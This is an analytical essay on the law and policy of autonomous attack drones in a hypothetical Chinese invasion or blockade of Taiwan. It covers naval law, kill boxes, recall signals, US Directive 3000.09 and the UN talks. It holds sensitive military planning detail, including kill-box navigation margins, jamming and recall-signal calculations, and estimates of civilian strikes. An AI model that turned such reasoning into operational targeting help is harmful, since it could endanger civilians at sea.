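The San Remo Manual exempts ships that have surrendered from attack, and it forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. A ship can surrender by lowering its flag, stopping its engines or putting its crew into lifeboats. An operator watching video might recognise these signs, but a simple radar seeker would not detect them.

Older weapons such as torpedoes can't detect a surrender either, and that doesn't make them unlawful. But a missile reaches its target within minutes of someone deciding to fire it, while a drone may search for an hour and attack a ship that surrendered after the drone was launched.

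Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that half of all hits fall on ships already hit, so disabled ships would be a common problem. Many of those ships could still fight, so attacking them again would be lawful. Hitting an abandoned hulk would bring hardly any military advantage and could kill survivors in the water nearby. Taiwan could lower this risk by leaving gaps between salvos and checking the results where possible, though the gaps would give the fleet time to recover.

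After a battle, the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires both sides to search for shipwrecked and wounded people where possible. Small coastal rescue craft are exempt from attack. A warship that stops to pick up survivors generally remains a lawful target, but the attacker must still consider nearby civilians and exempt rescue boats. The convention also gives special protection to neutral ships that answer a call for help.

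The convention also requires hospital ships to be white with large red crosses, and governments to give the enemy each ship's name and description at least ten days before using it. Taiwan could load those descriptions into drones with cameras, although an infrared camera might not show the crosses at night. For drones with only radar, Taiwan would have to keep kill boxes away from the ships' known routes. China is not allowed to disguise warships as hospital ships, and attacking under that disguise would be perfidy, a forbidden abuse of the enemy's trust.

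### The comparison with sea mines

Navies have long used sea mines, which attack without a person choosing the individual ship. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 restricts sea mines but does not ban them. Drifting contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control, and anchored ones as soon as they break loose. Countries may not lay contact mines off enemy ports solely to stop commercial shipping. They must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If they can no longer watch the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

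The convention covers only mines that explode on contact, so it doesn't directly govern drones or even modern magnetic mines. The San Remo Manual applies similar ideas to mines in general. Countries must record where they lay them, provide safe alternative routes for neutral ships and help remove the mines after the war. They must also give notice that they have laid mines, unless the mines can explode only against military targets.

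A drone is safer than a mine in one important way, because it can be gone within two hours, while a forgotten mine can kill fishermen decades later. But a mine stays in place, so ships can avoid it if they know where it is, whereas a drone searches for ships and may stray outside its kill box.

The one-hour rule for drifting mines is a useful model for drones. A drone with a range of 300 km at 50 m/s can fly for 100 minutes. If a timer disarmed it an hour after launch, it would still have 33 minutes to search at the far edge of the outer layer. Drone boats need such a timer more, because they have the range to travel for almost 14 hours, and a boat that runs out of fuel with a live warhead is in effect a drifting mine.

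### The comparison with exclusion zones

An exclusion zone is an area that a country at war warns ships to avoid. The San Remo Manual accepts such zones only as an exceptional measure. The country must announce the zone's location, duration and restrictions, and keep it no larger than military necessity requires. It must also provide safe passage for neutral ships where the zone would seriously block their access to ports and, if military requirements allow it, where the zone affects normal shipping routes.

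Declaring a zone doesn't make every ship inside it a target. The manual and the Newport Manual both say that the same law applies inside and outside the zone. According to the Lieber Institute's summary, even if the exclusion zone that Russia declared in the Sea of Azov and the northern Black Sea was lawful, Russia still could not lawfully attack civilian and neutral ships there that were not military objectives.

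Past wars support this reading, although navies have often ignored it. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones. It did not base his sentence on breaches of submarine law, partly because the Allies had fought in similar ways. In 1982 a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone Britain had declared around the Falkland Islands. The cruiser was still a lawful target because it was an enemy warship, which Britain could attack inside or outside the zone.

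| | Sea mines | Declared exclusion zone | Kill box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | required, unless the mines can hit only military targets | required | no rule of its own |
| Time limit | drifting mines: harmless within an hour of losing control | no longer than strictly necessary | chosen by the commander |
| Neutral ships | safe alternative routes | safe passage, with exceptions | general duties of precaution |
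| Lawful targets | military objectives | military objectives | military objectives |

A kill box is an instruction to a weapon and doesn't change the legal status of the water. But it may affect a fishing boat in the same way as a minefield, so the same kinds of warning make sense. A warning would clear some civilians from the area and make any ship still there look more suspicious. The ship's captain may not have heard the warning, though, as happened with the Indian ship that a practice Harpoon missile hit near Hawaii in 1988.

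Taiwan could announce a large danger zone as soon as the bombardment started, recommend a route east of the island for civilian ships, and secretly set smaller kill boxes inside the zone. Publishing the zone's boundary would reveal little to China, because the invasion fleet has to cross the strait anyway. Friendly governments would need to repeat the warning by satellite and radio in case China had cut Taiwan's communications.

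### Blockade and quarantine

China could try to force Taiwan to submit by controlling its shipping instead of invading. A blockade is an act of war that closes a coast or port to ships of every country. It must be publicly declared, effective and impartial, and its sole purpose may not be to starve civilians. A quarantine, as analysts use the word, would be more limited. According to the Belfer Center report, Beijing would probably announce stricter customs inspections, and coast guard and maritime safety vessels would board cargo ships near Taiwan's main ports.

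*PRC Uses Legal Warfare to Support Maritime Blockade Against Taiwan* (Dobashi and Sasaki, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, describes Chinese laws that empower the coast guard and navy to intercept and detain foreign ships. It also explains that a blockade is lawful under international law only if an international armed conflict exists. Declaring a blockade would therefore undermine Beijing's claim that Taiwan is an internal matter. A quarantine avoids this problem by presenting the operation as police work.

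If no armed conflict existed, the wartime targeting rules would not apply. Taiwan could not lawfully attack a Chinese warship just because it was a warship, and would need a justification such as self-defence. Better recognition software would not solve this problem, because a drone could correctly identify a coast guard cutter and still start a war by attacking it.

The ships would also be close together. Hybrid CoE's *China's maritime hybrid warfare* (2026) describes how China uses its navy, coast guard and militia together while staying below the threshold of war. The Council on Geostrategy's *Challenging China's maritime militia* (2026) describes a "cabbage strategy" in which fishing vessels swarm around a target in coordination with other parts of the Chinese state. During a boarding, a foreign cargo ship and a Chinese cutter might be only metres apart. A drone that missed the cutter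 could kill neutral sailors from countries Taiwan needed as allies.

The Belfer Center report predicts that US leaders would not use fully autonomous weapons in a blockade, partly because crewed or remotely controlled craft can already watch the Chinese ships and escort merchant vessels. It would also be hard to program a weapon to be neither too aggressive nor too passive, and leaders would want to decide for themselves whether China had crossed a red line. An autonomous tripwire might not deter Beijing either. The United States could say that its drones would attack any Chinese vessel entering Taiwan's waters, but it could not easily prove that it had authorized them to do so, and Chinese ships could test the threat gradually.

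Jamming could also occur in a blockade, according to the report. If China cut the links to remotely controlled drones, the United States would lose some of the alternatives the argument relies on. A drone without a link can still navigate, take pictures and return home without permission to fire, so losing the link would be a reason to give it more autonomy in flight but not in choosing targets.

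Mines raise a stronger objection. According to the report, leaders might still use "advanced smart mines" in a blockade, but a mine that identifies its target by a ship's signature also attacks without a person selecting that ship. Laying it defensively doesn't remove the risk of a mistake. Mines near Taiwan's harbours could also endanger the merchant ships the island would need for food and fuel. The case for withholding autonomous attack drones therefore applies to most smart mines too, at least until open war begins.

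If China started sinking ships, the wartime rules would apply and Taiwan could attack the warships enforcing the blockade. Taiwan would still have reason to keep people in charge of choosing targets, because relief ships might be sailing through the same waters as the blockading fleet. Under the San Remo Manual, China would have to let essential food through if Taiwan's civilians were short of it, though the Newport Manual finds no such customary duty. Blockading warships also stay on station for days or weeks, so Taiwan would have more time to identify each one than it would during a landing.

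## What human control remains once a drone is on its own

When a drone loses its link over the strait, the only human control left is what its commander programmed before launch. How much control that provides depends largely on how long the drone flies alone. An FPV drone that loses its link 1.2 km from a landing craft flies alone for about 43 seconds. A one-way attack drone that loses its link 40 km out, flies on to the far edge of the outer layer and searches for half an hour is alone for about 43 minutes. A fishing boat at 8 knots would move less than 200 m in the first case and more than 10 km in the second.

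### What a commander can set before launch

A commander can limit the area, the time, the type of target and the number of weapons, and can decide what the drone does if it loses its link.

An area limit is only as accurate as the drone's navigation. On an 80 km flight by dead reckoning, a heading error of 1 degree and a wind forecast error of 2 m/s can together put the drone about 3.5 km from its computed position. If Taiwan has checked a 20 km square for civilian ships, the commander would have to leave a 3.5 km margin on every side to keep most attacks inside it. The drone would then be programmed with a 13 km square, which covers only 42% of the checked area. Better navigation would therefore protect civilians and let Taiwan attack more of the fleet.

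A time limit is more dependable because a drone can keep time with its own clock, no matter how heavy the jamming is. It also limits how outdated the commander's information can become.

The commander can describe a target only in terms that the drone's sensors can measure. "At least 100 m long" or "transmitting with an air-defence radar" would work, but "carrying troops" would not.

The number of drones launched limits the harm they can do. In the case of 200 warships among 2,000 fishing boats, about a third of the ships the classifier flags are civilian. If a commander launches 100 drones, half break down and the rest pick flagged ships at random, about 17 will head for civilian vessels. With only 20 drones, about three will, but the raid will also threaten only a fifth as many warships.

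The hardest instruction to choose is what a drone should do when it loses its link to the operator. If it ditches in the sea, China can stop the attack by jamming the link. If it keeps searching for targets, jamming no longer protects the Chinese fleet, but nobody in Taiwan can call the drone off. A compromise is to let the drone finish an attack only on a target that an operator has already approved. This suits an FPV drone that has locked onto its target, but it is useless in the outer layer, where no operator will have seen a target.

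### What nobody can do after launch

Once a drone loses its link, nobody can check whether the ship it has found is a ferry full of passengers, or call off the attack if a ceasefire begins or a friendly ship enters the area.

Taiwan could restore the ability to call off an attack much more easily than the ability to check a target. Checking a target requires video, whereas a coded recall order might take only 100 bits. Even with jamming 100,000 times stronger than the signal, Shannon's formula allows about 14 bits per second in a 1 MHz channel, so the order could in theory get through in about seven seconds. Real radios perform much worse, but Taiwan could repeat the order while the drones were in the air. The drones would not have to transmit, so they would not reveal themselves. An antenna on a 500 m hilltop, if it survived the bombardment, could reach a drone flying at 50 m anywhere in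 the outer layer.

A recall signal could be compromised if the PLA recovered a drone from the sea and extracted the code, and a commander could never be sure that every drone had received the signal. Taiwan could instead have drones attack only while they keep receiving permission. That would be safer for civilians, but the PLA could then stop the attacks by jamming that permission signal. A recall order combined with a short time limit seems the better choice for an invasion, since the time limit would stop any drone that missed the order.

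### The three cases under Directive 3000.09

An FPV drone with a target lock is semi-autonomous under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive expressly includes in this category weapons that use terminal guidance "to home in on selected targets", provided that an operator decides what to attack. The drone is still semi-autonomous if its lock slips to a neighbouring landing craft, because the classification depends on what the weapon is intended to engage. The directive treats such a slip as a failure and calls hitting something that nobody meant to hit an "unintended engagement".

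The boundaries of this class become less clear when software suggests the targets. A pilot who accepts every suggestion within a second has formally selected each target but has used very little judgment.

Whether a one-way drone sent into a kill box counts as autonomous under the directive depends on its orders. Under the directive's glossary, an operator can select "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as a target group, but not a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank. A drone ordered to attack any ship in the box, or any destroyer, is therefore autonomous. The whole invasion fleet can count as one "target group" only if the commander means particular ships whose position someone knows.

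The glossary also counts homing weapons that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker, once switched on, will detect only the targets the operator selected. A Harpoon fired at a tracked group of ships fits this description well. It covers 80 km in under six minutes, during which ships at 15 knots move about 2.6 km. A drone takes 27 minutes to cover the same distance, and the ships move 12 km. If the drone then searches for another half hour, it is hard to argue that it will detect only the selected ships. Two identical drones could therefore fall into different classes depending on whether Taiwan had a fresh report of the fleet.

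A swarm that reassigns targets is semi-autonomous if it only divides up ships that an operator has selected as a group, because the directive lists "prioritizing selected targets" among the tasks a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. If one drone finds a new ship and the swarm adds it to the group, the swarm has selected a target and is autonomous.

Tan describes a case between the two. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. The same question would arise if an invasion fleet released its landing craft while the drones were on their way, and the directive does not resolve it.

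| | FPV drone with target lock | One-way drone in a kill box | Swarm that reassigns targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the ship | pilot | drone | swarm, within limits an operator sets |
| Time alone, in the examples above | about 43 seconds | about 43 minutes | as long as a single drone on the same flight |
| Who can call off the attack | pilot, until the link fails | nobody without a recall signal | nobody without a recall signal |
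| Class | semi-autonomous | autonomous, unless sent at a particular flotilla | semi-autonomous only if it keeps to the selected group |

Some weapons can be used in either autonomous or semi-autonomous mode. Tan reports that Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, which would make them semi-autonomous in use. Taiwan is buying hundreds of these drones, so its commanders may one day have to decide whether to keep requiring an operator's approval when a drone loses its link.

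### Whether control before launch is enough

Those who think the remaining human control is enough can point to US policy on human judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment means people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require them to control it manually. The US government also argued in a 2018 paper that automatic targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less harmful to civilians.

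Pilots can also make poor decisions. During a landing, an FPV pilot with a grainy analogue picture and a few seconds to decide may mistake a rescue boat for a landing craft. A commander who plans a kill box an hour earlier has more time and can consult a lawyer. Commanders already accept similar limits on their control when they use torpedoes and anti-ship missiles.

Human Rights Watch (2023), by contrast, calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, raises a moral objection: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." A practical objection is that a commander who does not know which ship the drone will attack can weigh the expected harm of the whole raid, but not the harm of sinking that ship.

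Responsibility is also harder to assign. In the case of the scattered tanks, Tan finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for an unlawful attack on something else.

Much of the practical disagreement is about whether the commander's information is still true when the drone attacks. It nearly always will be for an FPV drone that is on its own for 43 seconds. It will probably be true enough for a drone sent during a landing at a fleet that Taiwan located minutes earlier. It may well be out of date for a drone boat that waits at sea all day, and no setting chosen before launch can make up for that. The moral objection doesn't depend on how old the information is. Someone who thinks a person must decide on each killing will reject even a perfectly accurate kill-box drone, and presumably many sea mines too.

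### What the directive requires of a new weapon

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. An August 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. This makes the rule adaptable, but readers can't tell from its text alone whether a given kill-box drone complies.

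The testing rules require developers to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request further input from an operator. A drone without a link can't request input, so if spoofing means it can't determine whether it is inside the kill box, it has to end the attack. This gives the PLA an incentive to spoof drones and designers a reason to build ones that can detect when their position data is unreliable.

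The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. A recall signal would meet this requirement more convincingly than a timer. Lawyers must review the weapon, and operators must have training in what it can and cannot do.

Autonomous weapons usually also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target.

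LUCAS needs no such review while an operator chooses its targets. A version that chose its own ships would need both reviews, even though the drone is already in service. A weapon with semi-autonomous and autonomous modes would also need both reviews if the forces meant to use both modes. After approval, a weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside what officials approved. This could be a problem in a war where drone software has to change within days. A new radio setting is unlikely to need a review, but retraining the ship-recognition software after a day of mistakes might.

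The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, such as automatic guns that shoot down missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

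A kill-box drone fits none of these categories. It attacks ships instead of intercepting missiles, and no operator supervises it when it has no link. The directive does not cover mines, so a mine that recognises a ship by its signature does not need the review that a drone doing the same thing would.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which would include a Chinese invasion. The waiver covers only the review, so the rules on human judgment, testing and legal advice would still formally apply, though there might be little time for testing. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, report every year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

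US policy permits autonomous weapons, but it is hard to tell whether any have passed the review. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. As of mid-2026, Tan knew of no report that US forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

### The dispute over the revision

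The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The aim was to speed up the use of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", on the grounds that rival countries were adopting AI with little regard for human oversight.

The memorandum calls for looser rules, but it also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning people can watch what a system does and take "corrective action" when necessary. Nobody can monitor a drone that has lost its link over the strait. Either the drones would need a recall signal, or the Pentagon would have to interpret "corrective action" as fixing the software between raids.

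A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision that weakened safeguards could lead to attacks on US troops, allies and civilians. He also warned that an enemy could trick American weapons into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict US bases or overflights. In a war over Taiwan, American drones might fly from Okinawa or Yonaguni. If a decoy led one of them to sink a Japanese fishing boat, Japan might stop the flights.

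Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon had studied this risk and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back from Hegseth's office.

Others were less worried. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he also wanted Congress to write the human role into law. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. A defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, though it may be current practice. It defines weapons that need no further action by an operator and sets out how to approve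 them.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would set firmer rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would write the existing review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also require the weapons to allow supervision by an operator, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

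These rules would be difficult to apply to a kill-box drone. If a weapon only has to allow supervision when a link is available, a drone with a radio would comply. If supervision has to be possible throughout the attack, the rules would exclude the drones that Pettyjohn and Campbell want for the outer layer. Keeping records is also a problem because a one-way drone destroys its memory when it explodes, but the forces could still keep the order, software version and settings for each launch. The Pentagon's test office would have to check the weapons, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

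The dispute extends to the companies that make AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over the model's use in fully autonomous weapons, among other things. The June memorandum orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that observers largely see this order as a response to the disagreement with Anthropic.

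The Pentagon had until 3 September to issue the new directive. As of 2 December there was no public report that it had done so, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. The defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of a revision before the public does. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued work on its Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Vincent, the memo of 30 November scheduled instructions to the services on careers in robotics for 4 December and gave officials until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's powers.

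### The UN talks and Taiwan's own rules

International rules are even less settled. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

A draft text took shape over three years. Its central standard, as quoted by the Indian news site ThePrint, is "context appropriate human judgment and control". The draft goes further than the American directive, which requires only judgment, but "context appropriate" is as open to argument as the directive's "appropriate". According to the peace organisation WILPF, the number of states that wanted to start negotiating on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026. While the group of experts was still settling the text, Turkey's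 delegate called it "a significant achievement" and a solid basis for further work, according to a United Nations transcript. Another transcript shows that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Geo News's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". The decision does set a date,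 but any agreement would come in late 2028 at the earliest and would still need enough countries to ratify it.

Taiwan has no seat at these talks because it can't join the convention. The People's Republic has represented China at the United Nations since 1971. Beijing takes part in the talks, and in 2022 it proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons whose features included being impossible to stop, killing indiscriminately and evolving by learning. If a weapon must have all of these features, few real weapons would meet the definition, and a kill-box drone with a timer would not.

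The American directive doesn't bind Taiwan either, though Washington can attach conditions to the drones and software it sells. The rules Taiwan's own forces would follow are less clear. In December 2025 the legislature passed an Artificial Intelligence Basic Act that lists human autonomy and accountability among its principles. These are too general to settle whether a drone may choose a ship to attack, and it is uncertain how far the act binds the armed forces. The defence executives who spoke at a forum in October 2026 promoted autonomy as a way to speed up wartime decisions, according to Focus Taiwan. Faster decisions would help during a ten-minute landing run, but they also leave less time to check a target.

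Taiwan could regulate kill boxes by law without waiting for a treaty. It did this with anti-personnel landmines in 2006, when it passed a law restricting them although it could not join the international ban. A similar law could require a named commander's approval for each kill box, a time limit on every drone and a record of what the commander knew about civilian ships at the time. The precise settings could stay secret. Publishing the rules would do Taiwan little military harm, and foreign shipowners and governments would know what to expect before a war began.
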